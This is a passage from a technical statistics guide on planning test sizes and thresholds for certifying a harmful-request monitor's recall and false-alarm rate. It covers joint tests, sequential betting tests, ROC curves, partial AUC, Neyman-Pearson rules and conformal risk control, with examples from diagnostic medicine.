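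| Harmful items (misses allowed) | Power | Harmless items (false alarms allowed) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 (28) | 98.4% | 2,665 (18) | 91.7% |
| 298 (21) | 95.4% | 3,020 (21) | 94.4% |
| 263 (18) | 92.9% | 3,603 (26) | 97.2% |
| 251 (17) | 91.9% | 3,949 (29) | 98.1% |

The first plan is the cheapest of the four if harmful and harmless items cost the same. The second is cheapest if a harmful item costs ten times as much as a harmless one, the third if it costs twenty times as much, and the fourth if it costs forty times as much. No plan with fewer than 239 harmful items can reach 90% joint power, because the recall test alone would have less than 90% power.

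### Published sample sizes

Medical statisticians have tools for this problem. A free calculator from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) tests the same joint hypothesis, using either the normal formula or simulations with exact and approximate intervals.

A 2014 paper in the *Journal of Investigative Medicine* provides sample size tables for testing sensitivity and specificity jointly. The tables use exact bounds, and at any sample size above the listed one, power stays at or above its target. For a minimum sensitivity of 75%, an expected sensitivity of 85% and 90% joint power, the listed size is 220 patients, plus 220 healthy people if the specificity figures are the same. On average, joint testing raised the sample size by 30%, while allowing for the sawtooth in power changed it by about 6%.

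The figure of 220 is probably higher than an intersection-union test needs. The paper also treats the 5% significance level as a joint probability, which implies a level of about 2.5% for each test. The normal formula gives 204 people at that level but only 168 at 5%, and using exact tests and allowing for the sawtooth in their power would add a modest number to either. These tables give a valid test for certification, but probably with a larger sample than necessary, because they provide a joint guarantee meant for confidence regions.

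The strep throat example errs in the other direction. Korevaar and colleagues' 179 infected and 76 uninfected children give 90% power for each rate separately, but only about 81% joint power. By the same formula, 90% joint power would take 217 infected and 89 uninfected children. However, they planned to recruit about 511 children with sore throats, of whom about 332 would be uninfected. With that many, the specificity test would be almost certain to succeed, so the joint power would be close to 90%. The 81% applies only to a study that collects the two groups separately, as most AI evaluations do.

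The normal formula can be further off when expected error counts are small. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Shiota, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave the smallest sample in every setting compared. Showing that sensitivity is above 80% when it is really 95%, with a fifth of participants having the disease, required 158 participants under the normal formula, and 181 and 185 under two exact methods.

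*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on testing cattle for tuberculosis, reports a larger gap. Estimating a specificity of 99.5% to within half a percentage point required 765 samples by the approximate method and 1,226 by the exact one. The approximation may not account for the whole gap, because the approximate figures match a textbook formula for the width of an interval, which has no term for power. The paper's advice to use exact methods near 100% is still sensible, because they take little computation.

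### When the predicted rates are uncertain

Power is calculated for one assumed pair of true rates. If the developers' 0.5% comes from a small pilot, the 90% power figure assumes that the pilot was right. Bayesian methods instead average the power over a probability distribution for the true rates. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Wilson, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) calls this average the assurance and applies it to sensitivity and specificity together. Its target is a sufficiently narrow interval for each rate, whereas a certificate requires each rate to be within its limit.

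Shiota and colleagues address the second kind of target and use two separate priors. The design prior describes what the planners believe about the true rates, and they use it only to choose the sample size. They use the analysis prior in reaching the final verdict. A study succeeds if, given the data, the probability that sensitivity exceeds its minimum and the probability that specificity exceeds its minimum are both high enough.

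Their example is a planned study of PIVKA-II, a blood marker for liver cancer. An earlier study had correctly classified 141 of 168 patients and 140 of 153 healthy people. The new study succeeds if there is a 90% posterior probability that sensitivity exceeds 75% and a 90% posterior probability that specificity exceeds 80%. The planners want an 80% chance of success, which requires between 357 and 413 participants, depending on the analysis prior. With sensitivity as the only criterion, the study needs 289 to 345, compared with 181 to 209 under conventional methods that treat the earlier sensitivity estimate of 83.9% as the true value.

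A Bayesian calculation can easily require a larger sample, but Wilson and colleagues found that it can also reduce the sample when suitable earlier data exist. For a certificate, though, counting the developers' own earlier results in the final verdict would make the test less independent. A uniform analysis prior avoids this, and Shiota and colleagues recommend it as the default. It makes almost no difference to the pass rule, which becomes the exact test with one extra error-free item added. A zero-failure plan for a 1% limit therefore needs 298 items instead of 299.

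The design prior is more useful because it can show that no sample size would be enough. Suppose the 0.5% prediction in the running example comes from a pilot with 2 false alarms in 400 harmless items. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is below 1% is only about 76%. The chance of certifying the monitor can't get much above that, however many items the evaluator tests, because a monitor with a worse rate should fail. Shiota and colleagues mark such cases as unattainable and advise planners to check for them before searching for a sample size. In practice, the evaluator can ask for a bigger pilot.

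### Is the joint test too conservative?

In *Testing for similarity of multivariate mixed outcomes using generalised joint regression models*, Hagemann, Marra and colleagues (2024) describe the intersection-union test as quite conservative, especially with small samples or many separate tests. For example, the plan with 298 and 3,020 items passes a monitor that is exactly at both limits only about 0.25% of the time, although 5% is permitted. Westphal and Zapf also found, in their more realistic simulations, that bad tests passed less than 0.5% of the time against a target of 2.5%.

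But those low rates describe monitors that should fail, so rejecting them more often than required does no harm. The evaluator still can't safely relax either test, because a monitor may do so well on one error rate that only the other test can reject it. For example, a monitor with 90% recall that never raises a false alarm always passes the false-alarm test, so its overall pass rate is its pass rate on the recall test, about 4.9%. If the evaluator allowed 22 misses instead of 21, that rate would rise to about 7.5%.

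Hagemann and colleagues propose a different test, which looks only at the largest of several differences and uses simulation to find its cutoff. They designed it to compare how two groups of patients respond to a drug, where benefit and toxicity in the same patient are correlated. The test needs a common threshold for all outcomes, so they rescale where necessary. A monitor's two error rates come from different items, so there is no such correlation to model, and the intersection-union test is much easier to explain to a developer whose monitor has failed. A good monitor passes the joint test less often than either test alone because it must pass both, and the right way to make up for this is to add items.

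### Looking at the data more than once

All of the plans so far have one analysis, at the end. Adding items after a failed test and testing again gives a monitor more chances to pass. Suppose an evaluator starts with 299 harmless items and allows no false alarms, and after each failure continues to the next row of the table, allowing one false alarm in 473 items, then two in 628, and so on. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of passing a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, but such a monitor has an 11.8% chance of passing at least one of the first five tests, at 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 items.

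Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, simulated repeated looks at the data for medical risk models. They used 40 patient profiles whose true risk was exactly at the decision threshold, and counted how often an ordinary 95% interval wrongly excluded the threshold for at least one profile. With one look, this happened in 18.9% of 1,000 simulations, more than 5% because any of the 40 intervals could be wrong. It happened in 53.9% with four looks and 76.2% with 20. These percentages would be lower for a test of one or two rates, but they would still rise with the number of looks, because each look adds another chance of error.

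Foo and Chang remedy this by fixing the schedule in advance and dividing the significance level among all the looks and profiles. This lowered the error to 0.4–0.5%. The error is well below the permitted 5% because the correction ignores how strongly the looks overlap. In the running example, five planned looks would each get a significance level of 1%. Passing at the first look would then require 459 harmless items without a false alarm, instead of 299.

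An evaluator who wants to look after every item can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version in which the interval after n items extends on either side of the observed rate by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

It works for any quantity between 0 and 1, but it is too wide to be useful for rare errors. If the observed false-alarm rate stays at 0.5%, about 617,000 harmless items are needed to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

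Methods based on betting are far more efficient. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, treats the evidence against a hypothesis as the winnings of someone who bets against it in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this to AI audits. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and stops when it has grown to 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks the results.

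For the false-alarm test, the evaluator can multiply the stake by 0.995/0.99 for each harmless item that the monitor lets pass, and by 0.005/0.01, or one half, for each false alarm. With no false alarms, the stake reaches 20 after 595 items, and each false alarm adds about 138 more. A monitor with the predicted false-alarm rate of 0.5% would pass after about 1,940 harmless items on average, well under the 3,020 in the fixed plan. The same method for recall would need about 180 harmful items on average, compared with 298 in the fixed plan. The evaluator can run the two bets separately and certify the monitor once both stakes have reached 20.

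The number of items betting needs varies a lot from run to run, and some good monitors would need far more than 3,020 harmless items to pass. If the evaluator can't test more than that, a good monitor is more likely to pass under the fixed plan. Betting works well for an evaluator who can keep generating items cheaply, but the fixed plan is better if the whole test set has to be commissioned in advance.

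*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) certifies teams of AI agents in this way. It reports that the error-rate guarantee held when its software was tested on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 tasks, each stream with a success rate exactly at the limit. It also notes that a system stays certified once it reaches the threshold, whatever happens later. In one demonstration, the system passed at task 14 and then failed 340 times in a row, and the certificate remained valid. Keeping the certificate is correct if the system's success rate never changes, but after 340 straight failures an evaluator should conclude that the rate has changed and withdraw the certificate.

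## ROC curves and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The plans so far assume that the developers fixed the monitor's threshold beforehand. Often the monitor only gives each item a score, and the developers want to know how much recall it can reach at an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 1%. The evaluator can estimate this from the ROC curve, but must then use the same test data to find the threshold and to measure recall there. This makes the estimate less precise than it would be at a threshold fixed beforehand.

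### From scores to a curve

To build the curve, the evaluator sorts the test items from highest score to lowest and lowers the threshold past them one at a time. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing. Each harmful item moves the curve up by 1/n₁ and each harmless item moves it right by 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless items.

Suppose a monitor ranks four harmful items (H) and five harmless ones (N) from most to least suspicious as H, H, N, H, N, N, H, N, N. The ROC curve is a staircase. It rises to 50% recall before the first false alarm, moves right to a 20% false-alarm rate, rises to 75% recall, moves right to a 60% false-alarm rate, rises to 100% recall, and then runs along the top to a 100% false-alarm rate.

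More harmless items make the steps in the ROC curve narrower, but the step width, 1/n₀ for n₀ harmless items, does not measure the curve's accuracy. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on intrusion detectors, describes 1/n₀ as a counting increment, not a confidence limit. With 100 harmless items, the curve has a point at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, but the true rate at that threshold could be several times higher.

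The area under the curve (AUC) in the tiny test is 0.80. This is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful item has the higher score, here 16 out of 20 (a tie would count as half). It is also the average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%.

### Equal areas and unequal recall

An evaluator with a 1% limit on false alarms cares only about the part of the ROC curve at or below that rate, but 99% of the AUC's weight is on false-alarm rates above it. A comparison of two hypothetical monitors shows how misleading the AUC can be.

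Monitor A scores 90% of harmful items above every harmless item but doesn't distinguish the remaining 10% from harmless ones. Its recall at a false-alarm rate f is 0.9 + 0.1f. Monitor B scores 90% of harmless items below every harmful item but doesn't distinguish the remaining 10% from harmful ones. Its recall is 10f until f reaches 10%, and 100% after that.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
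| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 90.1% | 10% |
| Recall at 10% false alarms | 91% | 100% |
| Average recall from 0% to 1% false alarms | 90.05% | 5% |

Monitor A could block requests automatically at a 1% false-alarm rate, while monitor B would miss nine harmful requests in ten. Real monitors can have a milder form of monitor B's problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports one with an AUC of 0.957 but only 64% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate.

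Medical statisticians have long made the same complaint about the AUC. *Sample-Size Determination for Diagnostic-Accuracy Studies Involving Binormal ROC Curve Indexes* (Obuchowski and McClish, 1997) describes two alternatives and shows how to plan studies for both. One is recall at a single false-alarm rate. The other is the partial area under the curve, which covers only a chosen range of false-alarm rates. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average recall in the last row of the table.

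### The variance of recall at an estimated threshold

Let t be the threshold with a true false-alarm rate of exactly f, and let R be the true recall there. In the test, chance makes the observed false-alarm rate at t equal to f + e₀ and the observed recall R + e₁. If e₀ is positive, too many harmless test items scored above t, so the evaluator has to raise the threshold until the observed rate falls back to f. This costs about s·e₀ of recall, where s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The error in the estimated recall is therefore

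estimated recall − R ≈ e₁ − s·e₀

Li and Yu (2026) prove this approximation in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, which uses the curve to compare treated and untreated people in randomised experiments. Their variance formula has an extra term because each person could have been in either group. The term disappears for a monitor test, where the harmful and harmless items are separate, independent samples. The two errors are then independent, and their variances add:

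variance = R(1 − R)/n₁ + s²·f(1 − f)/n₀

The first part is the ordinary sampling error of recall at a known threshold. The second comes from estimating the threshold, and it grows with the slope of the ROC curve. The slope equals the density of harmful scores at the threshold divided by the density of harmless scores there. At a low false-alarm rate, few harmless items score near the threshold, so the slope is often steep.

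A common model for working this out is the binormal curve, which assumes that some rescaling of the scores makes them normally distributed in both groups:

R(f) = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(f))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, a is the distance between the two means divided by the harmful group's standard deviation, and b is the harmless group's standard deviation divided by the harmful group's. With b = 1 and a = 3.61, recall is 90% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the slope of the ROC curve at that point is about 6.6.

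With 300 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the harmful items contribute 0.00030 to the variance of recall and the harmless items contribute 0.00043, so the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. Increasing the number of harmless items to 10,000 lowers the standard error to about 1.9 points. With only 1,000 harmless items, adding harmful ones cannot lower it below 2.1 points.

This can greatly change the sample size for a certificate. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is above 90%, with 95% confidence and 90% power, and that it is really 95%. With the binormal model and b = 1, the normal approximation gives these plans:

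| Harmless items | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 19,000 |
| 2,000 | 475 |
| 3,000 | 358 |
| 10,000 | 266 |
| No limit (threshold known exactly) | 239 |

Harmless items usually cost less than harmful ones, so an evaluator whose recall estimate is too imprecise should check the harmless sample first. Unlabelled data may also help. *ssROC* (2023), a paper on algorithms that identify patients' conditions from their records, shows that combining a labelled sample with unlabelled records can make the estimated threshold more precise.

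Such a test certifies a point on the ROC curve, not the threshold that the developers will use. If they estimate the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate from 1,000 harmless items, the true rate will vary around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 1.3%, so guaranteeing a 1% limit for the deployed monitor requires a threshold with an estimated rate below 1%.

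### Intervals that are too narrow

An ordinary confidence interval for recall treats the threshold as known, so it ignores the uncertainty from estimating the threshold on the harmless items. In the example with 300 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, a nominal 95% interval calculated this way would contain the true recall only about 79% of the time.

Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, used simulations to compare the Wilson interval, a standard interval for a single proportion, with a bootstrap that resamples both groups and re-estimates the threshold each time. With 60 items per group, a false-alarm rate of 6.7% and a true recall of 50%, the Wilson interval contained the true recall in 72% of simulations and the bootstrap interval in 96%.

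The bootstrap also failed when the false-alarm rate was very low. At 0.27%, where the true recall was 10%, the average estimate was 22%, and the bootstrap interval contained the true recall only 40% of the time. Sixty harmless items are too few to estimate a threshold that only about one harmless item in 370 exceeds. The estimated threshold is close to the highest harmless score in the sample, and resampling the same 60 items can't produce a higher score. The true false-alarm rate at that score averages about 1.6%, so recall there is higher than at 0.27%.

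*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) reports the opposite problem on MORPH, a dataset of face images, where Wilson intervals contained the true value more often than they should have. The settings differ because comparisons between faces reuse the same people. The paper also found that smoothing the scores improved the bootstrap when miss rates were low. An evaluator would benefit from simulating the planned test to check coverage before relying on either kind of interval.

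### The price of a partial area

A partial area reflects a monitor's recall throughout the acceptable range of false-alarm rates, whereas recall at exactly 1% doesn't reflect performance at 0.5%. But the partial area can be harder to estimate. The table shows approximate standard errors for the binormal monitor with 90% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, again with 300 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. All three measures are averages of recall, so their standard errors are in the same units.

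| Measure | True value | Standard error, empirical curve | Standard error, binormal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 99.5% | 0.15 points | 0.12 points |
| Average recall from 0% to 1% false alarms | 82% | 4.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 90% | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |

The AUC is by far the most precise, because all items contribute to it and most of the curve lies close to 100% recall. The partial area depends heavily on the ten or so harmless items with the highest scores. It is even less precise than recall at 1% because it also gives weight to false-alarm rates such as 0.1%, where only one harmless item in 1,000 scores above the threshold.

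The last column uses the variance formulas in *DESIGNROC*, Obuchowski's program for planning comparisons between two tests. Fitting a binormal curve reduces the standard errors because every score helps determine the two parameters, a and b. The smaller standard errors are trustworthy only if the binormal model is right about the extreme tail. In Dowd and colleagues' simulations with exponential scores, a curve fitted assuming normal scores was biased, and a larger sample did not remove the bias. For a safety monitor, the likely problem is a small group of harmless prompts that score as high as harmful ones, as with monitor B. A smooth curve fitted mostly to ordinary prompts could easily miss them.

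A test on the partial area can have more power than one on the full area despite its lower precision, because the partial area can differ more between monitors. Monitors A and B have the same AUC, so no sample size would distinguish them by it, but their average recall below 1% false alarms differs by 85 percentage points. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) found that tests on partial areas detected differences more often than tests on the full area, once the samples were large enough for the tests to keep their stated error rate. That took about 30 observations per group in some settings and 80 in others.

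In the paper's data example, the strength of the evidence varied substantially with the chosen range, so the paper recommends defining the range in advance. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* makes the same point about the range and warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack power. An evaluator who tries several ranges and reports the best result has the same problem as one who does this with several monitors.

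A stricter version counts only the area under the curve inside the target region, where the false-alarm rate is at most a set maximum and recall is at least a set minimum. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) finds that a test based on this measure came closer to the intended 5% error rate as either the sample or the area grew. This is discouraging for the running example, whose target region covers only a thousandth of the ROC square.

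Estimating power for partial areas usually requires simulation. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial with software, reports that a single power analysis with 1,000 simulations may take one or two hours, because each simulation needs its own bootstrap. That is little effort compared with commissioning hundreds of harmful test items.

### One point or the whole curve

A confidence interval at one false-alarm rate is enough if the evaluator chose that rate before seeing the data. If the developers want to choose an operating point after seeing the curve, the evaluator needs a confidence band, which contains the whole true curve (or a stated part of it) with 95% probability. Joining separate 95% intervals doesn't produce such a band, because the chance that at least one of them misses the curve grows with the number of intervals, just as the chance of a false positive grows with repeated looks at the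 data.

A band uses the same standard errors as a single-point bound but a larger multiplier. For a one-sided 95% lower bound at a single point, the multiplier is 1.645. The simplest band, the Bonferroni band, divides the 5% chance of error equally among the points. With 20 false-alarm rates, its multiplier is 2.81, so it would need about 2.9 times as many items to match the precision of the single-point bound. For the binormal monitor with 300 harmful and 10,000 harmless items, an observed recall of 90% would give a lower bound of about 87% from the single-point bound and 85% from the band.

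Bonferroni's method ignores the fact that neighbouring points on the curve tend to be wrong in the same direction. The sup-t band takes this into account, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that Bonferroni bands are wider in large samples. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) gives a procedure of the sup-t type for ROC curves:

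1. Estimate the curve and its standard error on a grid of false-alarm rates in the chosen range, one percentage point apart.
2. Simulate the curve's random error, for example 1,000 times, by giving the observations random weights.
3. For each simulation, record the largest error on the grid, measured in standard errors.
4. Use the 95th percentile of these largest errors as the multiplier for a one-sided band.

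A grid this coarse would be useless for a monitor with a 1% limit, so the evaluator would need a finer one between 0% and 1%. Bands are also least reliable in that range. Li and Yu construct their band only over an interior range of the curve and treat the extreme tail, such as the top 0.1% of scores in the reference group, as a separate problem. The tail contains so few observations that the usual estimates of the slope become unreliable, so Li and Yu had to develop a new one.

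Some methods called ROC bands target a curve other than that of the monitor being tested. Zheng, Yang and Song (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance*, construct separate bands for uncertainty in sensitivity and in specificity. They use conformal prediction, which sets error margins from held-out data without assuming a particular distribution. Their stated target is the curve that a classifier would trace on the test items if it knew each item's true probability of being positive. A band for that ideal curve can show how far a monitor might be from the best possible one, but it is less useful for certification, which needs a lower bound on the actual monitor's recall.

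### Sample size for the AUC

An evaluator may still want to certify an AUC, for instance to decide whether to run a larger test of a monitor. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, set the sample size to give a chosen probability that the lower end of the AUC's 95% confidence interval will be above a target value. They call this probability the assurance. They calculate it for one assumed true AUC, so it works like ordinary power, unlike the Bayesian assurance of Wilson and colleagues.

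With θ for the true AUC and θ₀ for the required lower limit, the total number of items is

n = [(z₁₋β + z₁₋α/₂) / (logit θ − logit θ₀)]² · V/(θ²(1 − θ)²) · π/3

where 1 − β is the assurance, 1 − α is the confidence level and logit θ is ln(θ/(1 − θ)). V is the variance of the AUC estimate multiplied by n, and depends on θ, the ratio of the group sizes and the ratio of their standard deviations. The factor π/3 allows for the usual method of analysis, which doesn't assume normal scores.

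The formula gives 412 items, half in each group, for a true AUC of 0.90, a lower limit of 0.85, 80% assurance and equal standard deviations. The lower limit exceeded 0.85 in 83.4% of 10,000 simulations with that sample size. Shu and Zou also replaced a commonly used variance formula that tends to overestimate the number of items needed.

Those 412 items would give only a rough estimate of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, because only about two of the 206 harmless items would score above the threshold. If the curve is binormal with b = 1, recall at that rate is about 30%, with a standard error of nearly 10 points.

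### Joint inference at the Youden cut-off

Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The threshold then depends on both groups of scores, so the estimates of recall and the false-alarm rate are no longer independent. An evaluator who chooses the threshold and measures both rates on the same data therefore can't multiply the two powers from the fixed-threshold plans to get the joint power.

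Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off*, propose a joint confidence region that accounts for this. They assume that the ratio of the two score densities follows a simple formula, such as the log of the ratio being a linear function of the log score, but leave the shape of one group's distribution open. The best threshold is the score at which the ratio equals 1. They work out how the errors in sensitivity and specificity vary together, and construct the region on a logit scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%.

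In simulations with 50 or 100 items per group, their nominal 95% regions contained the true pair between 93.8% and 96.3% of the time. Some other methods did far worse. One assumes that a power transformation makes the scores normal. When the scores came from beta distributions and the true Youden index was 0.7, its coverage was 58.1% with 50 items per group and 34.6% with 100. Coverage fell because the additional data made the region smaller without correcting its bias.

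The simulations favoured the new method because its assumed formula for the density ratio held in all of them. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to antibody data from 42 infected and 58 uninfected healthcare workers, where the formula fitted well. With only 100 people, no method could estimate the two rates very precisely, but theirs gave a region with an area of 0.039, compared with 0.072 to 0.088 for four of the rival methods and 0.41 for the fifth.

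The best cut-off can also be hard to estimate precisely. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that the estimate's variance grows when the equation that defines the cut-off is nearly flat around the solution. In the paper's simulations, this happened when the two groups' scores overlapped most, and the paper recommends bootstrap intervals in such cases.

For a monitor with a strict false-alarm limit, the Youden cut-off is usually the wrong threshold. The ROC curve has a slope of 1 there, so a small change in the threshold changes recall and the false-alarm rate by about the same amount. The binormal monitor with 90% recall at 1% false alarms would have 96.4% recall at its Youden cut-off, but with 3.6% false alarms. A very precise joint region around that point would correctly show that the monitor breaks the 1% limit there, although a stricter threshold would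 meet it.

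## Choosing a threshold and guaranteeing its error rates

Developers must choose one threshold before they put a monitor into use. If they try to meet a 1% limit on false alarms by scoring a sample of harmless items and taking the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them, the false-alarm rate on new data will exceed 1% about half the time.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 harmless items. The developers set the threshold at the 11th highest score, so the monitor flags the ten items above it. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly 1% of all harmless items exceed. On average, ten of the sampled scores exceed it, but the number varies from sample to sample. In 58% of samples, ten or fewer scores exceed it, so the 11th highest score lies below the ideal threshold and the true false-alarm rate is above 1%.

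Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and tuned a threshold on each one to keep the error rate within 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate within that limit, and cross-validation did no better. When they read the threshold off an ROC curve from separate test data, about 30% still exceeded the limit.

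### The order-statistic rule

Neyman–Pearson classification keeps one error rate within a limit with high probability and then makes the other as low as possible. Tong and colleagues do this by moving the threshold up to a safer rank. With L for the limit and δ for the tolerated chance of exceeding it, the steps for false alarms are:

1. Set aside n harmless items that played no part in training the monitor.
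2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that the k-th score is too low to serve as the threshold: v(k) = Σ C(n, j)·(1 − L)^j·L^(n−j), summing over j from k to n.
4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag every item that scores above the k-th score.

The formula works because the k-th score is too low exactly when at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal threshold, and each score does so with probability 1 − L. The scores can have any distribution. Here is the calculation for 1,000 harmless scores and a 1% limit:

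| Threshold | Rank k | Sample items flagged | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th highest score | 990 | 10 | 58% |
| 10th highest | 991 | 9 | 46% |
| 6th highest | 995 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 5th highest | 996 | 4 | 2.9% |

With δ at 5%, the rule picks the fifth highest score. The true false-alarm rate there averages 0.5%, half of what the limit allows, and the monitor loses some recall as a result. The binormal monitor from the previous section has 90% recall at 1% false alarms but only 85% at 0.5%. More harmless items reduce the loss:

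| Harmless items | Sample items flagged | Average true false-alarm rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 85% |
| 3,020 | 21 | 0.73% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 89% |

With fewer than 299 items, even the highest score is too likely to be below the ideal threshold. The minimum is the same as for a zero-failure plan. (For a 10% limit at 95% confidence the paper lists 45 items, and for a 5% limit at 90% confidence 29, but the zero-failure formula gives these the other way round.)

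*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applies the same rule to factory inspection and shows that it remains valid when scores are tied. With 150 defect-free images, the rule can't guarantee any false-alarm limit below 1.98%. Deng therefore used a 10% limit, and false-alarm rates on fresh images averaged between 4.8% and 6.8% across nine combinations of detector and imaging method. On a second dataset, one of six runs reached 12.3%, which is consistent with the rule because each run had up to a 3% chance of exceeding the limit.

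Sometimes there aren't enough items. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset with 31 patients in the class that needs protection, when a 5% limit requires at least 59. They avoid this minimum by assuming that the data are normally distributed. For a monitor, that assumption would have the same weakness in the extreme tail as fitting a binormal curve.

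### Adding a guarantee on recall

The rule gives no information about recall, so Tong and colleagues add a band. For each candidate threshold, they plot lower and upper bounds on recall against the upper bound on the false-alarm rate. The recall bounds come from harmful items held out from training. The band is valid only for a single threshold chosen in advance.

An evaluator who wants to certify both error rates at a threshold chosen from the data has to split the significance level between the two tests. At a fixed threshold, each test can use the full 5%, because which rate is unacceptable does not change from sample to sample. A threshold chosen from the data may be too low in one sample and too high in another, so the two tests' chances of error can add up to nearly 10%. Running each test at 2.5% keeps the total within 5%.

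With 1,000 harmless items, 300 harmful items, and the usual limits of 1% false alarms and 90% recall, the lowest acceptable threshold is now the fourth highest harmless score. The highest acceptable threshold is the highest one at which the monitor misses no more than 19 of the 300 harmful items. If the lowest is below the highest, every threshold in that range is certified, because raising a threshold never adds false alarms and lowering it never adds misses. The developers can then pick any of them, even after looking at the same data.

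If the running example's monitor has a binormal curve with equal spreads, it would get a certificate this way roughly 55% of the time. With 3,020 harmless items, the chance rises to about 95%. This is slightly better than the 90% chance under the fixed-threshold plan of similar size, because this method can place the threshold where the false-alarm rate is closer to 0.7% and recall is higher.

### An average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee

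Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer items. They choose the least conservative setting that satisfies

n/(n + 1)·(average loss on the sample) + B/(n + 1) ≤ L

where B is the largest possible loss on one item. For false alarms, the loss is 1 for a flagged harmless item and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With 1,000 harmless items and a 1% limit, the monitor may flag nine.

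Adding the next harmless item to the 1,000 in the sample makes 1,001. If the new item is equally likely to be any of these, and the threshold flags at most ten of them, the chance of flagging the new item is at most 10/1,001, just under 1%. The formula counts the new item as flagged, so the threshold can flag at most nine items in the sample.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee is an average over both the sample and the new item, so any particular threshold can be worse. In the table of ranks above, flagging nine sample items leaves a 46% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this kind of spread when they used 1,000 images to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical imaging model misses, and repeated this on 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87% with a standard deviation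 of 1.14 points, so if the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of the spread is noise in the 781 images they used for checking.

A company that recalibrates a monitor every week could reasonably want the average guarantee, since weeks with high error rates and weeks with low ones offset each other. A certificate for a single monitor should use the high-probability guarantee, because the monitor's users depend on the one threshold the developers happened to get.

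Conformal risk control also requires that a more conservative setting never increases the loss. A weighted sum of misses and false alarms breaks this condition because raising the threshold reduces one and increases the other, and the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. Two papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the chosen setting to be stable when the data change slightly, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a sample that is large relative to the number of candidate settings. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves on the original method, but its guarantee still holds only on average.

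### What it costs to try many candidates

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides the high-probability guarantee for any list of candidates, whether these are thresholds, prompts or whole monitors. For each candidate, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit, then corrects for the number of tests. With probability 1 − δ, every candidate that passes is within its limit, so the developers can use the same data to choose any of them. To certify both error rates, each candidate has to pass an intersection-union test.

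The table applies the normal formula to the running example, with 95% power for each error rate and the significance level split equally among the candidates (Bonferroni's correction):

| Candidates | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 3,129 |
| 5 | 447 | 4,830 |
| 20 | 577 | 6,251 |
| 100 | 725 | 7,865 |

Correcting for 20 candidates doubles the required sample, and correcting for 100 multiplies it by only 2.5. An evaluator with enough items to correct for 20 could instead use half of them to pick the most promising candidate and the other half to test only that one, at the full 5% level. This works well if one candidate is clearly the best. If several are close, the correction is safer because it gives each of them a chance to pass.

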